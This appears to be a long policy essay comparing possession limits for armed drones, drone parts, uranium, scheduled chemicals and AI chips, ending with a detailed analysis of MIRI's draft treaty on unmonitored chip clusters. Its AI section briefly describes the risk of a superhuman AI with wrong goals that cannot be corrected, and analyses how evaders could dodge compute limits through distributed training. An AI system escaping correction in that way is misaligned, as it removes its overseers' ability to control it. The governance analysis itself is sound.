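There is a reasonable case for both the second and third rows. The radius of blast damage grows roughly with the cube root of the explosive's mass, so the damaged area grows roughly with the 2/3 power. Weighting by damaged area makes sense if the worry is attacks on people in the open. Counting kilograms is simpler, and may be a better guide to what an arsenal could do to buildings. If the points are the mass raised to some power, the two arsenals are equal when that power is about 0.76, with A larger at lower powers and B larger at higher ones.

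Under a treaty ceiling of 60,000 points, B's owner would have to scrap 1,800 of its 3,000 drones if points depended on kilograms, and A's owner would scrap none. If points depended on area, A's owner would have to scrap about 4,800 quadcopters and B's owner none. Each government would know its own arsenal before the talks began, so governments debating the exponent would really be debating who has to disarm.

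A score based on munitions would also miss improvements in the drone itself, such as the jet engines that helped Shaheds get past Ukraine's defences.

The munitions are also hard to verify. Alwardt (2021), in *Arms Control of Unmanned Weapons Systems*, notes that an owner can sometimes remove or replace a drone's weapons and software, in which case an inspection shows only how the drone was configured that day. A score could use the heaviest load each model can carry, much as the CFE treaty counted every version of a listed tank. But an army's camera drone that could lift a grenade would then count as armed.

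The CFE Treaty set a separate ceiling for each category of weapon, so its negotiators never had to decide how many tanks were worth one aircraft. Altmann and Suter expect a successor treaty to need different categories for small drones too, based on wing type and size or payload. Separate ceilings seem more workable than a single combined score, although they would give designers a reason to build drones that fall just outside a category.

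### Weapons that armies use up within weeks

Even an agreed unit leaves the problem that armies use drones more like ammunition than like tanks. If drones enter and leave a stock at the same rate, then

average stock = drones delivered per day × average days before use.

Ukraine produced about 6,000 drones a day in 2024. If each drone waits two weeks before use, the average stock is 84,000. An army that uses more than two million drones a year could therefore comply with a ceiling of 100,000 without changing anything. If negotiators lowered the ceiling to 50,000, it could comply by getting drones to the front in eight days instead of fourteen.

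In peacetime the same ceiling would have a large effect. If nobody used the drones, the factories would fill an empty stock of 100,000 in 17 days and then have to stop or sell their output elsewhere. The ceiling would therefore limit how many drones a state could launch on the first day of a war, but not how many it could launch over the following year. Limiting the first day would still have some value, because preventing surprise attacks was one of the CFE treaty's main aims and a large first strike is what people fear most from swarms.

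But the benefit would depend on whether the treaty stopped states from stockpiling unfinished drones. The CFE treaty did not count equipment that was still in manufacture, which hardly mattered for tanks. If a drone treaty copied this exemption, a state could keep 200,000 nearly complete drones at its factories, without batteries or warheads, and finish them when it needed them. Counting every completed airframe would help. A cap on production would also help, but inspectors would then have to monitor many small workshops as well as army depots.

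The CFE timetable would also be too slow. States exchanged full data once a year, and with a two-week wait the whole stock of drones would turn over 26 times between declarations. A party could leave the treaty with 150 days' notice, in which time factories making 6,000 drones a day could produce 900,000. (The time a state needs to exceed a limit once it decides to is called breakout time.)

More frequent declarations would help in peacetime, but in wartime they would require a government to tell its enemy where it keeps its drones, which it would almost certainly refuse to do. A ceiling meant to remain in force after war breaks out would need another method of verification, and nobody has yet proposed a convincing one.

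### Why states would refuse a cap

Alwardt stresses that states treat their weapons as "black boxes" and don't want foreigners to examine the components or software. He adds that examining each drone would take so long that inspectors could not keep up with large numbers. Counting only the airframes would take less time and expose fewer secrets, but inspectors would learn less about what the drones can do.

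The major powers have less interest in limits than they had in 1990. Altmann and Suter observe that the most important countries are preparing for war and seeking technological superiority, which makes negotiations a remote prospect. They also argue that limits are easier to agree on before armed forces come to depend on a weapon. Armed forces probably already depend on small drones. Altmann and Suter's March 2023 report described the arms race in small drones as having only just begun, but armies have since started to buy them by the million.

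Smaller states would object for a different reason. Those that cannot afford many tanks or aircraft can use cheap drones to offset a larger neighbour's advantage, and they would lose that substitute if both sides had to accept the same ceiling on drones but no limits on other weapons. A ceiling in proportion to population or existing forces would be even worse for them, because it would allow them fewer drones than their neighbour. For Ukraine, a cap on drones that did not also limit Russia's missiles and artillery would be close to unilateral disarmament.

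This argument is strong against a treaty that covers only drones, but weaker against one that also covers other weapons. The CFE treaty dealt with a similar imbalance by capping five categories of weapons at once and setting equal ceilings for the two alliances, so the side with more equipment had to give up more. Altmann and Suter want armed drones included in any successor to the CFE treaty, and Alwardt agrees that such a treaty should cover unmanned weapons from the start. However, a broader treaty would take longer to negotiate, and no talks on European arms control are under way.

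Small states also stand to gain from a ceiling. Altmann and Suter warn that drones could make surprise attacks possible against a small country or a region near a border. A neighbour with a larger economy can usually build more drones as well as more tanks, so any advantage a small state has in drones may last only until its neighbour mass-produces them. A government that expects to be outproduced has reason to want a ceiling if it can trust the count of drones.

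### Why the Missile Technology Control Regime misses small drones

Even without a treaty on how many drones a state may own, governments can restrict what they sell to one another. The main agreement among supplier countries to restrict missile and drone sales is the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR). Altmann and Suter describe its rules as of 2022.

The strictest controls, in Category I, apply to missiles and drones that can carry at least 500 kg for at least 300 km. The 500 kg figure is an estimate of what a country's first nuclear weapon might weigh. Category II, where members have more discretion, includes systems that can fly at least 300 km with a smaller payload. It also covers drones that can spray more than 20 litres of aerosol, whatever their range, because they could spread chemical or biological agents.

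These thresholds make sense for a regime on weapons of mass destruction, since a drone that cannot fly far or lift much cannot deliver a nuclear warhead. But they exclude almost every small drone. Of the 152 types in Altmann and Suter's database, only one, the jet-powered version of Ukraine's Comandor, exceeds 300 km. Most of the controls on components don't cover parts for small drones either, because they apply to parts for systems that exceed the range threshold.

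The regime also assesses each system separately, so the combined payload of many small drones does not count. A thousand quadcopters with half a kilogram of explosive each carry as much as one missile at the Category I threshold. A Shahed flies far enough for Category II, but Iran, which supplied the first ones to Russia, does not belong to the regime.

Members could in principle lower the thresholds, though Altmann and Suter consider such a drastic change far-fetched. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which also deals with exports, already covers drones designed or modified for military use, with no minimum size or range. Its members can refuse to export small armed drones, but it doesn't limit how many they build for themselves. It also does little about civilian quadcopters that are later turned into weapons.

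## Possession limits on civilian drones and their parts

Anyone can buy a quadcopter in a shop, and Stuart Russell's 2022 proposal is mostly about those buyers. Russell argues that once someone adapts a commercial drone's software for killing, copies of the software will spread worldwide with no practical way to stop them. Governments would then be able to control only the drones themselves.

He wants all manufacturers of civilian quadcopters and small fixed-wing drones to adopt know-your-customer rules, an idea from banking that would make sellers check who is buying and why. Manufacturers would also install geofencing software, which stops a drone from flying in certain places, and a hardware kill switch, which would let someone disable a drone whatever its software is doing. Governments would also use intelligence work to spot people who gather components in bulk or build assembly lines.

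Russell doesn't say how many drones is too many. Geofencing and kill switches would apply no matter how many drones someone owned, and both have weaknesses. DJI, the largest maker of civilian drones, built no-fly zones into its products for years, but in January 2025 it replaced most of them in the United States with warnings that the pilot can dismiss. A kill switch works only if it receives a signal, and someone with time and tools could remove it. Washington also seems unlikely to accept a switch that a Chinese company controls. Checking customers and monitoring bulk purchases are more promising, and a possession limit would need both anyway.

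Russell grants that none of this would help if armed groups could buy finished weapons. He cites the Kargu, a Turkish drone whose maker advertised an autonomous attack mode, and a United Nations finding that Kargus reached non-state forces in Libya despite an arms embargo. So he also wants a treaty banning autonomous weapons. In *Deliberating Autonomous Weapons*, Trager suggests pursuing nonproliferation instead of a ban, because the major powers do not agree to give up the technology.

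### The uranium precedent

Russell's first precedent is the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rules on how much uranium individuals can buy or possess, which he presents as a reflection of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The licence for small quantities actually dates from 1961, seven years before that treaty opened for signature. Nor does it mention private individuals. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Small quantities of source material*, it covers companies, government agencies, and research, educational and medical institutions. They can hold natural or depleted uranium and thorium without applying to anyone, within these limits:

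- In forms that people could inhale or swallow, such as powder, a holder may have 1.5 kg at any one time and receive 7 kg in a calendar year.
- In other forms, a holder may have 7 kg at any one time and receive 70 kg in a year.

Anyone who wants more needs a specific licence, which the Commission issues to a named applicant. Some consumer products that contain a little thorium, such as gas lamp mantles, need no licence.

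For decades the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had little idea who was using the small-quantity licence, because suppliers did not have to report their sales. Officials knew of six distributors in the mid-1980s and could find only one in 2005. The Commission's *Distribution of Source Material to Exempt Persons and to General Licensees* (2013) therefore placed most of the burden on suppliers. A company that makes the initial sale of the material to small holders now needs a specific licence, and every January it must name each customer that received more than 50 grams in any quarter. Small holders can still sell to one another without telling the Commission.

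The same rule cut the limit for powders and similar forms from 6.8 kg to 1.5 kg, because studies had found that some users could expose workers or neighbours to more radiation than the rules for other licence holders allowed.

A nuclear weapon requires far more uranium than these limits allow. The International Atomic Energy Agency uses ten tonnes of natural uranium as its benchmark for one weapon. A buyer would need about 1,400 front companies to hold that much at 7 kg each. If each company instead moved its full yearly allowance of 70 kg to a secret store, 143 companies would be enough, which shows why a limit on holdings also needs a limit on purchases. Even then, the buyer would have to enrich the uranium or make plutonium from it, whereas a stock of drones needs no step that difficult.

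Split purchases are a bigger concern with some other radioactive materials. *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2022), a report by the US Congress's audit office, the GAO, warned that separate purchases could add up to a quantity in a more dangerous category. Its main recommendation was still open in March 2026.

### The chemical precedent

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons but allows industry to use many of the chemicals from which someone could make them. It sorts these chemicals into three lists, called schedules. Schedule 1 contains known weapons and their immediate ingredients, while Schedule 3 contains chemicals that industry uses on a large scale. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *The Chemical Weapons Convention Regulations* (2006), a guide for American companies, gives these thresholds:

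| Chemicals | A site declares above | Inspectors may visit above |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 100 g a year | 100 g a year |
| Schedule 2, strictest group | 1 kg | 10 kg |
| Schedule 2, middle group | 100 kg | 1 tonne |
| Schedule 2, all others | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3 | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |

Most of these are not possession limits. A company can make as much of a Schedule 2 or 3 chemical as it likes if it declares the work and admits inspectors. The thresholds measure what a site produces (or, for Schedule 2, processes or consumes), not what it stores. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Regime for Schedule 1 Chemicals and Facilities Related to Such Chemicals* does limit possession, but the limit applies to states. Each may have at most one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total, for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes.

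The Chemical Weapons Convention exempts most small users from declaration and inspection. A laboratory that makes less than 100 grams of Schedule 1 chemicals a year for research or medicine does not have to declare them. In 2006, about 600 of the more than 12,000 chemical plants in the United States were open to inspection.

For larger users, the burden depends on the chemical. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Regime for Schedule 2 Chemicals and Facilities Related to Such Chemicals*, inspectors give 48 hours' notice, stay for up to 96 hours, read records and take samples. The convention's *Regime for Schedule 3 Chemicals and Facilities Related to Such Chemicals* allows only 24 hours on site, after five days' notice. It also limits each country to 20 inspections a year at Schedule 3 sites and plants that make unlisted chemicals. The United States had more than 500 such sites in 2006,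 so each could expect an inspection about once every 26 years on average.

A company could try to stay below a threshold by dividing its work between years or between sites. For Schedule 2 chemicals, the Chemical Weapons Convention addresses the first tactic by applying the threshold to each of the previous three years, so a site stays on the list after a single year below it. Dividing work between sites is harder to prevent. Governments also declare national totals, including trade with each partner country, and inspectors can compare one country's exports with another's imports. A mismatch would show that something is missing but would not identify who has it.

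### What a licence for drone fleets might look like

A drone rule could combine the uranium limits with the chemical declarations. The numbers here are invented, and serve only to show how the parts would fit together:

| Drones held at one time | What the holder must do |
|---|---|
| 1 to 9 | Register once; the seller records each serial number |
| 10 to 99 | Declare every drone each year, and report sales and losses |
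| 100 or more | Get a licence before buying, and accept inspections |

If a licence were required to own 100 or more drones, someone who wanted 10,000 without one would need 102 front buyers, each holding up to 99. If the threshold were 10, they would need 1,112. The lower threshold would make it much harder to split purchases this way, but it would also force surveyors, film crews and racing clubs to apply for licences. A compromise is to require owners of mid-sized holdings to declare their drones without needing a licence. Officials would then at least see if twenty companies with 90 drones each shared an address.

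They would see it only if all sellers reported to the same register and the rule counted companies with a common owner as one holder. The register would also have to cover private resale, since drones are resold far more often than uranium. A yearly limit on purchases would stop a buyer from keeping 99 drones and secretly passing on the rest. Even so, a militia with a foreign sponsor could probably find 102 buyers to act on its behalf.

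Light-show operators would need licences under almost any version of a possession limit. Displays with more than 3,000 drones were already becoming routine when Russell wrote, and one in Shenzhen in 2024 used more than 10,000. Operators have some of the largest private fleets in the world, and their drones follow a common program. But a typical show drone carries little more than a light, and often has no camera to find a target. A sensible licence might require operators to use models that cannot lift much, keep them in locked storage and account for each one after a show.

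Unlike a light show, a farm may need only two or three drones, but the largest agricultural models can lift 40 kg or more and are built to spray liquids. A rule that counted only airframes would put farms in the least restricted category and light shows in the most restricted, even though one farm drone can carry more than dozens of show drones. The rule would also have to account for payload, perhaps by requiring a licence at a lower number of drones for heavy models. Most farmers could still qualify for a licence easily, because they have land, a trade and a reason to own the drones.

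Delivery companies are relatively easy to supervise because they have fixed depots, keep maintenance records and already deal with an aviation regulator. Their fleets change constantly as drones crash or wear out, so inspectors would have to compare purchases with losses. An unusually high number of reported crashes would justify an inspection.

### Do existing rules depend on numbers?

The drone registration systems in the United States and the European Union set no general limit on how many drones a person may own. They exist mainly for aviation safety and to identify whoever is responsible for a flight. American businesses register each drone separately, while hobbyists register once for all their drones of 250 grams or more, although they have to list those that broadcast an identity. In the EU, operators usually register themselves rather than each drone and put the same number on all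 their drones, so the registration itself doesn't show how many they have.

The nearest American equivalent is a rule that the Federal Aviation Administration proposed in August 2025 for flights beyond the pilot's sight. A delivery company could operate up to 100 active drones under a simple permit, and a farming business up to 25, while larger fleets would need a certificate and closer supervision. The proposal counts drones in use rather than those in storage, but it shows that a regulator can base a licence on fleet size. US sales restrictions depend on where drones and parts are made, regardless of how many a customer wants. In December 2025 the Federal Communications Commission stopped approving new foreign-made drone models and critical parts.

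China's national drone regulation, *无人驾驶航空器飞行管理暂行条例* (State Council and Central Military Commission, 2023), divides drones into five classes by performance. It requires permission for swarm flights even where small drones can otherwise fly freely, but this requirement depends on how many drones fly together, not how many someone owns. Science and Technology Daily's *China Releases Mandatory Drone Standards* (2025) describes further standards on registration, activation and identification, which have been in force since May 2026. Activation could tie each factory-built drone to a named person before its first flight, which would make it much easier to count the drones people own.

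Export rules don't use a number either. In 2024, China announced that it would ban exports of otherwise uncontrolled civilian drones for military or terrorist purposes (Wu, 2024, *China is banning the export of drones*). Such a rule depends on what the exporter knows about the buyer, who may lie or resell the drones.

The city of Beijing briefly had a numerical limit. Existing storage facilities inside the Sixth Ring Road, an expressway 15 to 20 miles from the centre, could keep at most three drones or ten core components, according to UAS Vision's *Beijing Bans Drone Sales as Rest of World Buys Chinese Drones*. Caixin's *Beijing to Impose Sweeping Drone Sales Ban From May 1* (2026) reports that the city banned drone sales and rentals on 1 May 2026 and gave owners three months to register with the police.

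Accounts of this cap conflict. LatestLY's *China Implements Strict Drone Regulations in Beijing* describes it as a per-address limit for residents, while City News Service's *Beijing to Ban Drone Sales, Tighten Airspace Control* reports that storage facilities had to be outside the ring road. An owner with four drones may not have known whether they were legal.

The cap lasted about six months. Since 15 November, Beijing has banned people from owning or storing any drones, and The Straits Times' *Drone ownership ban comes into force in Beijing over security concerns* (2026) reports that violators face fines and confiscation. The authorities can exempt flights for purposes such as farming, research and emergency relief. The new rules followed a crash in June, when a small piloted plane hit the city's tallest skyscraper. According to ABC News' *Beijing bans drone possession in the city* (2026),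 the ban also covers key components, and the city offered subsidies to owners who sold or scrapped their drones.

A total ban is easier to enforce than a cap of three, and Beijing has unusual means of enforcing one. Even before the first rules took effect, Taobao, a large Chinese shopping site, would not let customers order a drone to a Beijing address (Newsday, 2026). The city also planned security checks at its entry points. TechSpot's *Beijing now bans owning and storing drones* (2026) notes that no other Chinese city bans ownership, and it is too early to know how many drones remain in the city.

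### Whether governments can control the parts

Limits on finished drones would achieve little if people could freely assemble their own. Hobbyists have built their own for years, and Ukrainian volunteers build attack drones at home from parts they order online. A small quadcopter needs a frame, four motors, a battery, a radio, a camera and a flight controller, which is a circuit board that keeps the aircraft stable and often runs free software. The National Interest's *How to Slow the Spread of Lethal AI* puts the typical cost of a drone flown by video link at about $400. Ten thousand of them would cost about $4 million, not counting explosives, storage and labour.

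Sanctions on Iran and Russia have not kept foreign parts out of their drones. In November 2022 Conflict Armament Research, a British organisation that traces weapons, reported that US-based companies had made 82% of the more than 500 components it had documented in Iranian drones recovered in Ukraine. A Ukrainian assessment that CNN obtained two months later listed 52 components from one Shahed drone, of which 40 appeared to be American. Many were ordinary electronics that distributors sell worldwide, so a shipment can pass through several countries before it reaches a weapons factory. Russia has greatly increased its drone launches since then.

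This is strong evidence that sanctions won't stop a determined state, but weaker evidence about private buyers. Russia can set up trading companies abroad, pay high prices and protect its factories from the police. A terrorist group has none of those advantages, although it needs far fewer parts.

Controls on parts can disrupt drone production when one country dominates supply. China makes most of the world's small drone motors, the rare-earth magnets inside them, and battery cells. When China sanctioned the American drone maker Skydio in October 2024, the company had to limit customers to one battery per drone. But Skydio was a known company with an established supplier. To stop an unknown buyer, sellers would have to recognise a suspicious order among thousands of ordinary ones.

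Motors are a much better candidate for control than frames or batteries. Limits on frames would not work, because anyone with a 3D printer or a sheet of carbon fibre can make them. Home builders still need factory-made motors and battery cells, but batteries have too many other uses, since similar cells go into electric bicycles and power tools. Motors of the right size and speed have fewer uses outside drones and model aircraft, so an order for 40,000 of them would be hard to explain.

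A limit on parts also has to specify which parts it covers. Ten motors are enough for two quadcopters, while ten flight controllers are enough for ten. Beijing's former cap of three drones or ten core components could therefore have been stricter or looser for parts than for whole drones, depending on the parts.

The onboard processor matters most for Russell's argument because it lets a drone find targets without a pilot, but it is also difficult to control. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence reported that a new Russian drone, the V2U, used an NVIDIA Jetson, a small computer sold for robots and cameras. Russell expected that cheap chips with built-in AI could eventually shrink autonomous weapons to a few centimetres, so that a million would fit in a shipping container. Governments could ask chipmakers to report large orders if only a few companies made such chips, but an order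 for ten thousand would look normal if the same chips also went into toys and doorbells.

Explosives may be easier to control than any of these parts, because most governments already license them. Arming 10,000 drones with half a kilogram each would take five tonnes. Explosives rules would give less protection against the miniature weapons that worry Russell most, because smaller charges would reduce that total.

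## A limit on unmonitored AI chips

The most detailed proposal for limiting AI chips is a draft international agreement that MIRI published on 18 November 2025 and has since revised. It would let people keep up to 16 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, at one site without declaring them. Larger clusters would have to be in declared facilities where inspectors could check what the chips were doing. The draft doesn't limit the total number of chips, so a state or company could still own a million if they were monitored.

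### Why MIRI wants a halt

MIRI wants to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Two of its leaders, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argued in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that building superintelligence with anything like current methods would lead to human extinction.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, want a halt until researchers can safely build AI systems more capable than people, which could take decades. Engineers do not write an AI model's goals in code. Training adjusts hundreds of billions of numbers inside the model, and nobody can set a particular goal by changing them by hand. They argue that if a system more capable than people turned out to have the wrong goals,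 there might be no chance to correct it.

Many AI researchers think the danger is real but smaller. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction if AI comes to outperform people at every task. They argue that even a 10% chance would justify a halt. Someone who puts the risk at one in a million would probably find the draft's restrictions out of proportion, however well its rules were written. MIRI accepts that governments do not yet have the political will to adopt the draft.

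The draft limits training directly, and the limit on chips is there to make the training limits enforceable:

- Nobody could train a new model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP.
- A training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need advance approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.
- Models that existed before the agreement could stay in use, but nobody could train them further with more than 10²³ FLOP.
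- Runs below 10²² FLOP would need no approval.

MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* concedes that FLOP is only a rough guide to what a model can do. A limit on abilities would be better, but developers can estimate FLOP before training a model, while they learn its abilities only afterwards, when it may be too late.

Nobody knows how much computation a superintelligence would take, so MIRI set its proposed ban well below the size of the largest training runs. A run at that limit, 10²⁴ FLOP, would cost about a million dollars, and training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took roughly four times as much computation. MIRI set the lower threshold at 10²² FLOP so that hobbyists would not cross it by accident.

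### What counts as a covered chip cluster

The draft requires owners to declare any "covered chip cluster", which is a set of chips with more computing capacity or more memory than 16 H100s. It treats chips as one networked cluster if they are in the same place, if fast links connect them, or if they work together on a task.

The capacity limit is 15,824 trillion FLOP/s, which is 16 times the speed of one H100. Limiting capacity rather than the number of chips stops an owner from replacing 16 old chips with 16 much faster ones. A single rack of 72 newer NVIDIA chips, the GB200 NVL72, has the capacity of about 164 H100s, or about ten times the limit. The draft also adjusts for numerical precision by multiplying the number of operations per second by the number of bits. An H100 performs about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers, so it gets about the same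 score either way.

Scher and colleagues chose a limit of 16 as a compromise. A lower limit would affect more ordinary users and would be harder to enforce, because small clusters are hard to find. A higher limit would make illegal training faster. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* compares them to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory.

The memory limit is 1,280 gigabytes, which is the total for 16 H100s with 80 gigabytes each. It applies to the memory attached to AI chips, which holds a model while the chips work on it. MIRI added this limit in April 2026 because some chips have a lot of memory relative to their speed, so an owner could collect many of them without reaching the capacity limit.

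Chips in the same place count together even if no cable connects them. Otherwise an owner could fill a warehouse with separate machines, pass an inspection and connect them afterwards. The draft's example is three servers in one building with eight H100s each, which together exceed the limit. Two such servers would be exactly at the limit, so they would be legal without a declaration. The definition doesn't mention ownership, so two university departments that shared a building might have to declare their servers jointly.

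The clause on links covers chips in different places if the total bandwidth between their machines is more than 25 gigabits per second. That is about 80 times as fast as the average American home connection but far slower than the links inside an AI data centre, so the clause should cover a data centre spread over several buildings but not neighbours who both own gaming computers.

The last clause covers chips that perform "workloads together", however slow the connection between them, so no one can legally avoid the rule by splitting one training run among many small sites. But an inspector who finds one small site still has to show that it is working with others.

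This limit applies mainly to each site, whereas the licence thresholds for drone fleets apply to each owner. A company could apparently keep 15 H100s in each of ten cities if it never used them together. A strict reader might apply the definition's opening words, "any set of AI chips", to all of a company's chips, but other parts of the draft allow small separate stocks. Owners would not be allowed to split up an existing large cluster to avoid declaring it.

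### How long 16 chips would take to break the rules

The limits on chips and on training are connected by a simple formula:

training FLOP = chips × FLOP/s per chip × utilisation × seconds.

Utilisation is the share of a chip's rated speed that the training run achieves. At full speed, 16 H100s perform 16 × 989 trillion, or about 1.58 × 10¹⁶, operations per second. To reach 10²² FLOP they need

10²² ÷ (1.58 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 632,000 seconds,

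or 7.3 days. Halving the utilisation doubles the time:

| Training FLOP | Meaning in the MIRI draft | 16 H100s at full speed | 16 H100s at half speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² | Approval needed above this | 7.3 days | 15 days |
| 10²³ | Limit on further training of old models | 73 days | 146 days |
| 10²⁴ | Limit on training new models | 2 years | 4 years |

Real training runs do not reach full speed. Scher and colleagues more realistically assume that the chips run at half their rated speed for 8-bit numbers. The chips process 8-bit numbers twice as fast as 16-bit numbers, so the results are still 7.3 days and two years.

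The largest legal unmonitored site could therefore pass 10²² FLOP in a week or two without the required approval. Scher and colleagues accept this because they consider training at that scale low-risk. They rely on the chip limit mainly to make the 10²⁴ ban hard to break. MIRI notes that a two-year training run would be unprecedented and that someone might discover it in that time.

The limit on further training of old models has less protection. An unmonitored site running at full speed could do 10²³ FLOP of further training in two and a half months, and it could start with a model that had already taken far more than 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models above 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, many of which developers had released for anyone to download.

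### Many small sites joined over the internet

The two-year figure is for one site working alone. Ten sites could in principle do the same work in about a tenth of the time if they could cooperate efficiently.

The first version of the draft relied on the difficulty of training a model across separate sites. In ordinary training, chips exchange results constantly, so they need very fast links. Newer methods let each site work alone for longer and then share a compressed summary of what it has learned, which an ordinary internet connection can carry. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that start-ups had already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) across continents.

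Someone could secretly collect thousands of chips at sites just below the limit. This would be illegal under the draft because the sites would be working together, but MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) concedes that the ban is hard to enforce. If inspectors found one site, its owner could say it was an independent, legal cluster.

The memory clause makes such a network less efficient because each site has less memory and can hold only a smaller model. The evader then has to train a small model for longer than is worthwhile, or divide a larger one between sites, which wastes computation because the sites have to exchange much more data. In the April 2026 post that announced the clause, MIRI estimated that it would nearly double the cost and require five times as many sites, and promised a full report.

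The full report, *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026), came out the next month. It again finds that an evader would need about five times as many sites to make an equally good model, but its estimate of the added cost is lower, at roughly 50% for a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP. The two cost estimates may be for training runs of different sizes, since the April post refers only to "frontier-scale" models.

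An extra 50% would not deter a government or a large company. Rahman estimates that without the memory clause, the hardware for a secret run of 10²⁵ FLOP would cost about $31 million. The clause would therefore raise the cost to perhaps $46 million. The number of sites probably matters more. Each site needs a building, electricity and technicians, and any technician might report it.

Size is also an obstacle, because each additional site contributes less useful work. Rahman estimates that a run of 10²⁵ FLOP costs $31 million and a run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs $3.8 billion, more than 100 times as much for ten times the compute. But exceeding MIRI's ban of 10²⁴ FLOP takes less than $2 million of hardware. The memory clause does little about runs that small, because one site at the limit could almost complete such a run in two years. MIRI's full report supports the claim that large secret runs have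 become more expensive and easier to notice, but the announcement goes further and describes the loophole as closed.

These estimates come from a simulator that extrapolates from published experiments, most of them much smaller. The largest public run of this kind that Rahman cites used 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP to train Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion parameters. That is about half the level at which MIRI would ban training, but 48 times the level at which a developer would need approval. Some of the simulator's assumptions, such as an unlimited supply of good training data, also favour the evader.

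Rahman advises against capping or monitoring internet traffic because too many ordinary customers have fast connections and evaders could disguise their data. He recommends combining the memory clause with a chip registry, rewards for whistleblowers and short-notice inspections. He rates the clause itself as moderately effective against both governments and private groups.

Some critics think the problem has no solution. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites the researcher Mueller, who argues that AI computation is "just distributed computing", so governing it would mean controlling all such computing, which is unrealistic at best. The paper calls this the strongest sceptical position in the literature, and warns that large training runs could stop being physically detectable within a decade. This is a serious objection to relying on the chip limit alone, but a weaker one to having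 a limit at all. An evader would still have to obtain the chips, and would need more of them than a single data centre would, because a scattered network wastes computation.

### How other proposals compare

Other researchers who want international limits on AI have proposed much higher thresholds. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) collects the thresholds from four proposals. The table also includes a figure from Yudkowsky and Soares's book, with processing speeds converted into H100-equivalents.

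| Proposal | Training banned above (FLOP) | Training monitored or licensed above (FLOP) | Chips monitored or licensed above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and Soares | – | – | 8 GPUs |
| Scher and colleagues (MIRI) | 10²⁴ | 10²² | 16 H100-equivalents |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ | – | – |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ | 10¹⁷ FLOP/s (about 100 H100-equivalents) |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ | 10¹⁸ FLOP/s (about 1,000 H100-equivalents) |

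The figure of eight comes from an earlier version of MIRI's draft, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the book's website. According to a footnote there, 16 is twice the number the book describes as clearly safe, but is probably still safe for some time. Scher and colleagues say the limit might have to come down to eight. That would double all the times in the earlier table, so a single site would need four years at full speed to reach 10²⁴ FLOP.

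*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system for pausing large training runs. It mentions 10²⁵ FLOP as a figure that regulatory proposals often cite, and doesn't derive it from an estimate of danger. The figure is also the threshold in the EU's AI Act.

*A Narrow Path* (2025), by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* (2023, revised 2025), by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, would both allow training runs a thousand times larger than MIRI would. *A Narrow Path* also proposes an absolute cap on processing speed of 10¹⁹ FLOP/s (about 10,000 H100-equivalents), and *Keep the Future Human* proposes one of 10²⁰ FLOP/s (about 100,000 H100-equivalents).

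MIRI's chip limit is by far the strictest of the four, but it leaves the smallest margin below its ban. Running at full speed, the largest unmonitored cluster under MIRI's draft would reach the banned level in two years. The largest unlicensed cluster would take about 32 years under Aguirre's proposal and more than 300 under Miotti's. To finish a banned run in two years, an evader would need about 16 such clusters under Aguirre's rules and about 160 under Miotti's, even if combining them wasted no computing power. The higher bans are therefore harder to break with clusters below the chip limits, but they also permit much more capable models. To match Aguirre's margin while keeping its ban at 10²⁴ FLOP, MIRI would have to limit unmonitored clusters to a single H100.

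### Whether the limit is too low

The most obvious complaint is that 16 chips are far too few to build a leading model. OpenAI's GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, according to an Epoch AI estimate that Rahman cites. Sixteen H100s running at half speed would take more than 260 years to do that much computation. If models of that size have not caused a catastrophe, a limit of 64 chips might look safe too, because 64 chips would still take about 66 years.

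Scher and colleagues would reply that the chip limit has to protect a ban at 10²⁴ FLOP, which 64 H100s at full speed would pass in six months. So the dispute is mostly about where to set the training ban. MIRI would set it below the level of existing models, arguing that methods will improve before any agreement takes effect and that a limit set too high could do irreversible harm. This is persuasive if superintelligence could arrive with little warning, but if dangerous abilities appear gradually, governments could start with a higher limit and lower it later.

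The limit would burden researchers with medium-sized clusters the most. A university that owned 24 H100s could keep them, but might have to move them to a monitored data centre and use them remotely. To train a model for a few weeks, it would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors. It would have to show them its code and data, and could use only methods on an approved list. The draft allows exceptions for areas such as medicine and self-driving cars, which would help some laboratories but probably not those that study general-purpose AI.

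### Graphics cards in ordinary computers

The draft's definition of an AI chip includes hardware made for something else that works well for AI, so a powerful gaming card could count. MIRI estimates that an H100 has 3 to 10 times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, so a covered cluster would need roughly 50 to 160 such computers in one place. A household would have far fewer, but a large gaming café or an animation studio could have that many.

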